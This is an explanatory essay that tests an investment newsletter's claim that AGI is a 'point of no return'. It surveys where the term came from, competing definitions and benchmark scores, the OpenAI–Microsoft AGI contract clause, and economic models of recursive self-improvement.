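# Artificial general intelligence as a point of no return, and how the idea is used to sell investments

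## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Researchers used the term first, several AI companies later made AGI their stated goal, and the term now also appears in marketing for investment advice. In August 2024 Eric Fry, an analyst at the newsletter publisher InvestorPlace, wrote in a promotional email that "Artificial General Intelligence is a point of no return for developing AI technology." In the next sentence, he described AGI as the moment when AI becomes smarter than the smartest human and also gains "sentience and free will".

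The only known copy of the email is a blog's repost, so the exact wording depends on that copy. Most of it fits what InvestorPlace published on its own site that month. In *The Arrival of AGI Is Imminent* (2024), Fry called AGI a "tipping point", defined it as AI "becoming smarter than the smartest human", and invited readers to the same free online event, the Road to AGI Summit of August 22. Fry did not mention sentience or free will there or when answering readers after the event, so the repost is the only evidence for that part of the quotation.

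Fry uses the sentence as a premise. The email starts from Amara's Law, the futurologist Roy Amara's maxim that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Fry treats recent enthusiasm for AI stocks as the overestimate, and AGI as what "99% of people" underestimate. From this Fry concludes that a great trade is "setting up right now", and says the free event will explain it.

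### Five claims in one

Taken with the text around it, the sentence contains at least five claims:

1. AGI is a definite event, with a before and an after.
2. AGI includes sentience and free will.
3. The event is irreversible.
4. It is near.
5. People should invest before it happens.

Fry states the first four claims and implies the last through the sales offer. Most of them can be true or false independently. AI might match people at nearly every task next year without feeling anything, or it might change the world permanently over forty years, with no single day when the change happened. The investment claim depends most on the others, because buying "before" something requires it to have a date.

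Fry's "smarter than the smartest human" also describes something well beyond the common definition of AGI. AI far more capable than any human in most or all domains is called superintelligence, and many writers treat it as a later stage. The opposite of general AI is narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. How general a system is differs from how well it performs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, illustrates this with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's complaint that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Fry's description of AGI includes both superintelligence and consciousness.

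Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. It is different from the ability to perform tasks. A thermostat can control the temperature of a room, but it presumably doesn't feel cold. Free will is different again, and means roughly the power to choose one's own aims. People often conflate sentience and free will. One expert in Imagining the Digital Future's *AI systems are being taught to master the game of humans* defines sentience as a sense of self that brings both subjective experience and the ability to pursue "a will of its own", but still lists superintelligence and sentience as separate predictions for 2040. Fry may have meant something more limited. *The Arrival of AGI Is Imminent* contrasts today's "weak" AI, which needs a person to prompt it into action, with AGI, which will not. A system could act unprompted without having any experiences.

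A point of no return is the time after which a particular group can no longer prevent or undo a particular outcome. During take-off, for example, an airliner reaches a speed past which the pilots can no longer stop before the end of the runway. Fry names neither a group nor an outcome, and "for developing AI technology" has at least two readings, so evidence for one may not support the other. It could mean that nobody could halt AI development once AGI exists, or that people would lose the power to correct whatever AGI does.

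A related claim is that AGI is inevitable, meaning that nobody can stop AI developers from building it. Fry comes close to this claim in *The Arrival of AGI Is Imminent*, describing the growth of AI as "inevitable". Inevitability differs from irreversibility, which concerns what happens after AGI is built. People could be free to refuse AGI, build it anyway, and then be unable to undo it.

The claim that AGI is near is an imminence claim, which can be tested only if it states a period. The email doesn't state one, and an editor's note above Fry's letter says only that AGI is "shockingly close". A week after the event, in InvestorPlace's *Answering Your Biggest AGI Questions* (2024), Fry told readers that "we really don't know when" AGI will enter their lives, but that it would be soon. The following January, in *Why You Need to Take Advantage of the "Pre-AGI Market"*, Fry (2025) advertised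 a broadcast called *1,000 Days to AGI*. That title would put the date at around the autumn of 2027.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud warned that advanced AI and self-copying factories that build things molecule by molecule could upset the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. He argued that reliance on human labour limits an arms race, because people tire, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain would remove those limits, and a fully automated war machine would act without delay or resistance.

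Gubrud's definition of AGI, the earliest known, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Unlike Fry's definition, it does not require consciousness. Gubrud wrote that such systems "do not have to be 'conscious'" or have any other ability that their work does not call for.

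The paper also describes what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In Gubrud's account, AI first reaches human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning. It then helps engineer its own improvements, outperforms the human engineers, and produces an "explosion of intelligence" that people can no longer follow. Gubrud connected this with the writer Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", a horizon past which nobody can foresee events. Gubrud wrote that if a singularity does lie ahead, one can argue that humanity is already in its "basin of attraction", and perhaps has been since the beginnings of technology. That is also a point-of-no-return argument, but it places the point long before AGI.

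Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time. The one that spread came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that he did not especially love the term but thought it better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

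One of those alternatives was "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel had two objections. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to a chess program like Deep Blue. And philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds, which Goertzel attributes to John Searle: that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. "AGI" carried no such thesis. It marked a contrast with narrow AI and a link to the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. (Goertzel was frank about the weak spots as well, among them that no real-world intelligence is ever totally general.)

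For some years, only a small community used the term. During the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in funding and confidence, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines, Goertzel told Musser. The researchers who wanted to try anyway held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and have met at an annual AGI conference since 2008.

Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and is its chief AGI scientist. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, also lists Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that have said they intend to build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, finds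 the term AGI "religious" and "sci-fi" and prefers "powerful AI", according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the word's history.

By September 2026 some executives were describing AGI as arriving or already here. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and told reporters that it likely marks the onset of AGI. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this answer as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, the researchers' association that grew up around Goertzel's term, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified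 a definition or a test.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The best AI systems now outperform most people on many hard intellectual tasks and can carry out long pieces of computer work on their own. Astra operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and produces finished documents. According to scores the AGI Society collected a week after its release, Astra answered 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Its results on practical work were more mixed, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating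 a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. These results are from September, so the best systems in December are at least this capable.

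### The investment terms

A stock newsletter is a paid publication that recommends investments to subscribers without managing their money. Free articles and events attract readers, who must subscribe to see the recommendations. Fry's campaign followed this model. *What "AGI" Is… and How to Get Ready for It* (Fry, 2024) announced a free event and a series of reports for a paid "elite trading service" called The Speculator. When readers later asked which stocks to buy, Fry replied in InvestorPlace's question-and-answer column that naming them "wouldn't be fair to my members", and pointed to a replay of the presentation, which includes one free pick.

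A company that wants to sell its own shares to the public needs a different document, called a prospectus. In the United States, the company files it on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets. The prospectus describes the company's business, its finances and the risks of buying its shares.

Companies raising money often cite a total addressable market, the revenue a company would earn if it captured every customer in a market. A firm with a $200-a-year product and 50 million possible buyers has a total addressable market of $10 billion a year, even if it has sold nothing. This is an upper limit on the firm's revenue, not a forecast. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so its total addressable market is most of what the world now pays people to do.

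## What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it would do. Other well-known definitions use mental abilities, scores on tests designed for people, or how efficiently a system learns, and the same system can do well by one measure and badly by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three of the most cited recent definitions and concludes that they describe three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. Anyone judging whether AGI has arrived therefore has to specify which quantity they mean.

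### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left open whether "humans" means the average worker or the best in each trade, and whether "most" is a share of jobs, hours or wages. Read literally, valuable work includes plumbing and nursing, so a brilliant system that can't do physical work could still fall short. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* warns that testing a system against this definition may be impossible without putting it to work, which legal or ethical objections may delay however capable the system is.

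OpenAI has also used more than one definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, lists another of them, AI that is "generally smarter than humans". When Microsoft first invested in it, OpenAI (2019) described a more ambitious system, with world-expert command of more fields than any one person, like Curie, Turing and Bach combined. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, uses an economic test, which METR's survey of definitions lists as world economic growth of 10% a year.

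Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". This is a demanding standard, because a system that lacks even one of those capabilities doesn't qualify. But the definition leaves out wages and physical work.

Shane Legg sets a lower bar for AGI, which is whether an AI agent can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Legg calls this "Minimal AGI" and regards it as the "natural minimum bar". Kahn asks which things and which people Legg means.

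Legg and a dozen DeepMind co-authors have since tried to make such comparisons measurable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty using private tasks, so that it could not have seen the answers in training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what percentage of them the system beats on each faculty.

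Kahn takes the paper to mean that AGI requires scoring at least at the human median on all ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at that level more cautiously, as "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts". They also admit that many of the abilities, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, lack good tests. Until such tests exist, nobody can fully profile a system.

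An earlier DeepMind proposal replaces the yes-or-no question with a ladder. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform and how broadly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds:

- Level 0 is no AI.
- Level 1, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person.
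- Level 2, "Competent", reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert", reaches the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", reaches the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms everybody.

A general system has to meet its threshold across most tasks, while a narrow one has to meet it only in its own field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is therefore virtuoso but narrow, and the chatbots of about 2024 are general but only "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones notes that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people previously meant by AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel fault the ladder for having six grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Readers also disagree about what the ladder implies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) takes Morris and colleagues to have placed current systems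 at "Competent" narrow AI, short of any level of genuine AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit scoring system. It requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors, who disagree about much else, include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the long-time deep learning critic Gary Marcus. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The abilities are measured with tests adapted from those used on people. Graders check by hand whether a system can, for example, alphabetise a list of nonsense words, follow the plot of a long film, or recall a grocery list it was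 given the day before.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
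| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI's models doubled their total score in about two years without improving on storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that other strengths can hide this gap. A model that can hold a whole codebase in its working memory seems to remember the project, but it has to load everything again next time. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would have a kind of amnesia and be far less useful than its score would lead people to expect. They acknowledge that equal weighting is a choice, and other weights would give other totals.

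They also distinguish AGI from several things people confuse with it, such as "Replacement AI", a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people and makes human labour economically obsolete. That is fairly close to what OpenAI's charter calls AGI. Because the two definitions of AGI differ, a forecast made with one doesn't apply to the other.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". He objects to scoring performance at all, and gives little weight to what a system already knows, because a developer can add knowledge by adding training data. The early ARC-AGI tests used puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the hidden rule, and applies it to a new grid. Most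 people can do this in seconds. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the second version of the test, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats anything below 5% as noise.

The third version replaced the static puzzles with interactive, game-like worlds that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the newly tested abilities, and presents the number of actions a player needs as a measure of how efficiently it learns. Scores therefore depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

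That gap closed within months. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between steps. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Which score counts depends on whether one thinks the model or the whole system is taking the test. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede the awkward consequence that a model then becomes "smarter" when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For judging claims of learning under Chollet's definition, the better setup seems fairer, since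 people taking the test also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

A player that forgot its reasoning after every move would be at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it learns.

### The same systems under each definition

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a typical claim that today's systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a loose performance-based definition that lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's learning test. The result under the charter was undecided for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another grader might differ on details, but the disagreement between definitions is easy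 to reproduce with newer systems. The table applies the same definitions to GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

| Definition | Is it AGI in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Beats an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Chollet: learns new skills efficiently | Close to yes, if ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of it |
| DeepMind's levels | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" needs comparisons with skilled adults across most tasks |
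| OpenAI's charter | Not shown; test scores don't measure how much paid work a system could take over |
| Legg: what people can typically do | Not shown; most people remember last week and learn from it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Not shown; without lasting memory the ceiling is 90% |
| Hassabis: all human cognitive capabilities | No, if even one is missing |

The entries on memory are the least certain. The zeros for storage date from 2025, and Kahn reported in March 2026 that models still trailed average people at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. A company that solved this could change several answers. According to Digg, Legg was still giving odds on Minimal AGI in November 2026, which suggests he didn't think it had arrived.

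The assessment in Chollet's row has changed the most. In 2025 his definition gave sceptics their best evidence, and a year later it is among the most favourable to a claim that AGI has arrived. Anyone who cited the low scores as evidence against AGI should now give the high ones some weight, although a high score on one test doesn't prove that a system learns efficiently everywhere.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved depended heavily on the question he was asked. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and whether that might happen within five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. Kahn reports that Huang then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but not "forever", so a company that briefly reached that value would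 count. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

Both remarks can be true. A system could pass Fridman's test with one commercial success, perhaps a short-lived one, and a fairly narrow set of skills. Passing would be weak evidence that the system can do most paid work or learn an unfamiliar task. Huang sells chips to AI companies, which is a reason to check his claim but not evidence against it. But headlines quoted "we've achieved AGI" without the test that gave the claim its meaning.

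### Can a vague term still be useful?

Toner argues that the choice of definition used to matter less because people expected AI to meet all of them at about the same time. That would have happened if AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, or from preschool to a doctorate. But AI capabilities are "jagged", very strong in some areas and weak in others. Astra, for example, did far better on FrontierMath than on Terminal-Bench 4.0. AI can therefore meet one definition years before it meets another.

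Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which is a useful landmark from far away even though its edges are blurred. In the early 2000s, when AI meant programs that read postcodes or filtered spam, "AGI" was a useful name for something much more capable. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. By early 2026, serious people had declared AGI achieved on at least three occasions, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner would retire the word and name specific milestones instead.

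Toner grants that many useful words are vague, and gives love, justice and freedom as examples. The word "bald" also works well enough, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

I don't think the comparison with baldness holds, because people who disagree about the cut-off still agree about who has less hair.

  

People who define AGI differently may disagree about which of two systems is closer to it. If one system takes over more office work while the other learns unfamiliar games faster, the first is closer under the definition in OpenAI's charter and the second is closer under Chollet's. More evidence about the two systems wouldn't settle the disagreement, because someone would have to decide which ability matters more.

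Whether that is a problem depends on what the word is used for, and Aguilera Briones distinguishes several uses. A word that helps people coordinate can be loose, and "AGI" has worked well enough as the name of a research community and a company's long-term aim. A word used to trigger early precautions can also be loose, since a false alarm may do less harm than a late one. But a word used to settle a contract, a regulation or a date has to be precise enough that people who want different answers reach the same one. "AGI" isn't yet that precise, and Fry's advice to invest before it arrives requires that precision. The looseness also protects sceptics, who can respond to every new result by changing the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues give this as a reason for fixing a score in advance.

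A better defence of the word is that if systems can go from below 1% to over 60% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, they may meet all the remaining definitions soon after the first, and the quarrel over definitions will look pedantic. This is plausible for definitions that measure cognition, but less so for the charter, if physical work counts, and for Nadella's growth test, which depends on how quickly firms and households adopt the technology.

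### Sentience and free will

Fry's email includes "sentience and free will" in AGI, but few technical definitions do. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can work out what another person believes, but none of their ten abilities involves feeling anything. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, but say that they judge what a system can accomplish, not how. The first of the six principles behind DeepMind's levels, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them, is to focus on "Capabilities, not Processes".

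The clearest exception comes from Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who made the term popular. Toner quotes their definition, in which the program controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Another definition from their book requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", which is closer to free will but does not mention feelings. So Fry's description has a precedent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) provides one for the part about beating the smartest human, since its sample definitions include one that requires AI to surpass the smartest people at every cognitive skill. Fry combines the most demanding requirements for both mental life and ability.

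A thought experiment shows why most researchers distinguish general intelligence from consciousness. Suppose a company builds a system that can do every job but feels nothing. It drafts contracts, diagnoses patients, designs bridges, comforts the bereaved and, through robots, lays bricks and changes dressings. It also learns new trades faster than any apprentice.

This system is AGI under the charter, and it would pass every test that Hendrycks, Burnell or Chollet could set. Employers would have the same reasons to use it, and the people it replaced would still lose their jobs. But it isn't AGI under Fry's description. The reverse case is common, since an animal such as a mouse can presumably feel pain but can't do accounting.

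A system can also be highly capable without having free will. The system in the example might do only what its owner asks and never choose its own aims. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" does not rule this out, because a worker can finish a long project without supervision and still not have chosen the project. Aguilera Briones finds that definitions often leave it unclear whether a system that acts only when prompted would count as AGI.

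Some philosophers would object that the example is impossible, because anything that functions exactly like a human mind would also have experiences. They may be right, but they would be inferring the feelings from the abilities, and the definitions are about abilities. Whether a capable system can suffer matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but has no obvious bearing on how much work it can do or what a customer would pay for it.

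### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, the term also helped define the scope of a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to build a product, which it thought would change its focus. Instead, it took $1 billion from Microsoft and planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) reported that the arrangement covered any technology short of AGI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

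The idea was that Microsoft could profit from the steps towards AGI without owning AGI itself, which might be the most valuable thing OpenAI ever made. OpenAI later explained on its website that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, including Toner, would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat reported that such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP here means intellectual property, such as the models and the methods for making them.

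OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the timing of that decision, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from the partnership and end Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had a lot to lose, since it had agreed in 2023 to invest a further $10 billion.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more definite test for AGI. Willison (2026) reproduces the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put the total at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition applied in addition to the charter's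 definition.

The $100 billion test is an odd definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent, and a very capable system might earn little if competitors gave away something similar. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it ensured that OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off before it had technology capable of paying its early investors in full. The reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, so someone would still have had to judge whether a system had that ability before the money came in. OpenAI was not close to earning that much. Kahn reports that the company told investors it took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

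The arrangement still caused friction. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms. Microsoft (2025) said that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The consequences were also smaller and more specific than before:

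- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which developers reach the models, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would end when the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

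The last item reversed the 2019 agreement, which was meant to keep AGI from Microsoft, by giving Microsoft access to it until 2032. Microsoft also held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published neither the panel's members nor its criteria, so outsiders could not tell how it would work. The same article quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella, who had dismissed the idea of claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written in March 2025 that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". A contract that changes on the day of AGI depends on people being able to tell when AGI has arrived, but Altman had predicted in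 2024 that they would not agree on even the year, in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed. The statement did not give the definition.

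Two months later, fixed dates and a payment cap had replaced the AGI condition. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now license them too. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention an AGI clause, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion.

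OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, good lawyers and full access to the technology. They tried at least three ways of deciding when AGI had arrived, then chose terms that did not require them to decide. According to The Decoder, citing The Information, they made the change because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The removal doesn't show that either company thought AGI was far off, since if they had thought it close, they would have had even more reason to remove a trigger that neither could predict. It also doesn't show that they found AGI impossible to define, because their private definition may have been workable.

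The timing also made it less risky for OpenAI to claim AGI. When it told reporters in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, none of its published terms with Microsoft depended on whether that was true. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue share would have been at stake.

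## Whether AGI would be a single event with sudden effects

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract so that nobody had to decide when AGI had arrived. Fry can't drop the question, because a point of no return needs a before and an after. AI may meet the various definitions of AGI years apart, so they don't mark a single moment. An older argument for a definite moment is that if AI becomes good enough at improving AI, progress could speed up so sharply that people would recognise the change under almost any definition.

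### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with extending the argument and popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

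The modern version asks for less than Good's machine. A system that could do everything AI researchers do might start the process even if it couldn't write a decent novel. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do AI research as well as the people who do it now.
2. Those systems produce a better generation of AI.
3. The better generation is also better at AI research.
4. Each generation therefore arrives sooner than the last.

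The fourth step could be false even if the first three are true. If a new generation is twice as good at research but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, the next generation will take longer. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow does not account for this.

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its methods, so that it can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In the slow case, each doubling makes research 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months. In the fast case, each doubling makes research twice as productive and the next takes 1.5 times as much work, so it takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months.

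| Doubling | Slow case (months) | Fast case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 9 |
| Third | 21 | 7 |
| Fourth | 28 | 5 |
| Fifth | 38 | 4 |
| **All five** | **about 116** | **about 37** |

In the slow case, progress slows down even though AI helps more each time. In the fast case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and on paper the laboratory completes infinitely many doublings within four years. This is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Physical limits would presumably change the numbers long before that, but five doublings in three years would already be a 32-fold improvement.

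Cunningham and colleagues give the general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With the human workforce and the supply of computing power held fixed, progress in algorithms feeds its own acceleration if

a + (b × c) > 1

The first term, a, measures how existing algorithms affect the rate at which researchers find new improvements. It is low when the easy ideas are gone. The second, b, measures how more capable AI affects that rate, and c measures how better algorithms affect AI's capability. Percentage growth slows if the total is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and keeps rising if it is above 1. The total is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.4 in the fast one.

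In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI might be different because it can help with the work of improving it, and b × c measures this effect. These numbers can change, so a laboratory could cross the threshold for a while, run short of something it needs, and fall back below it.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

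Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI was to a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared was about 9%. They think this figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

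The best-known evidence that AI is contributing more to its own development comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 as the company prepared to go public (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

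Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the corresponding gain in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, their output rises under a standard economic model by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. The estimate would fall to around 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job.

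The effect on the pace of AI progress is smaller again, because research also needs computing power. On one rough formula that Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up the whole process by about 1.8. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.)

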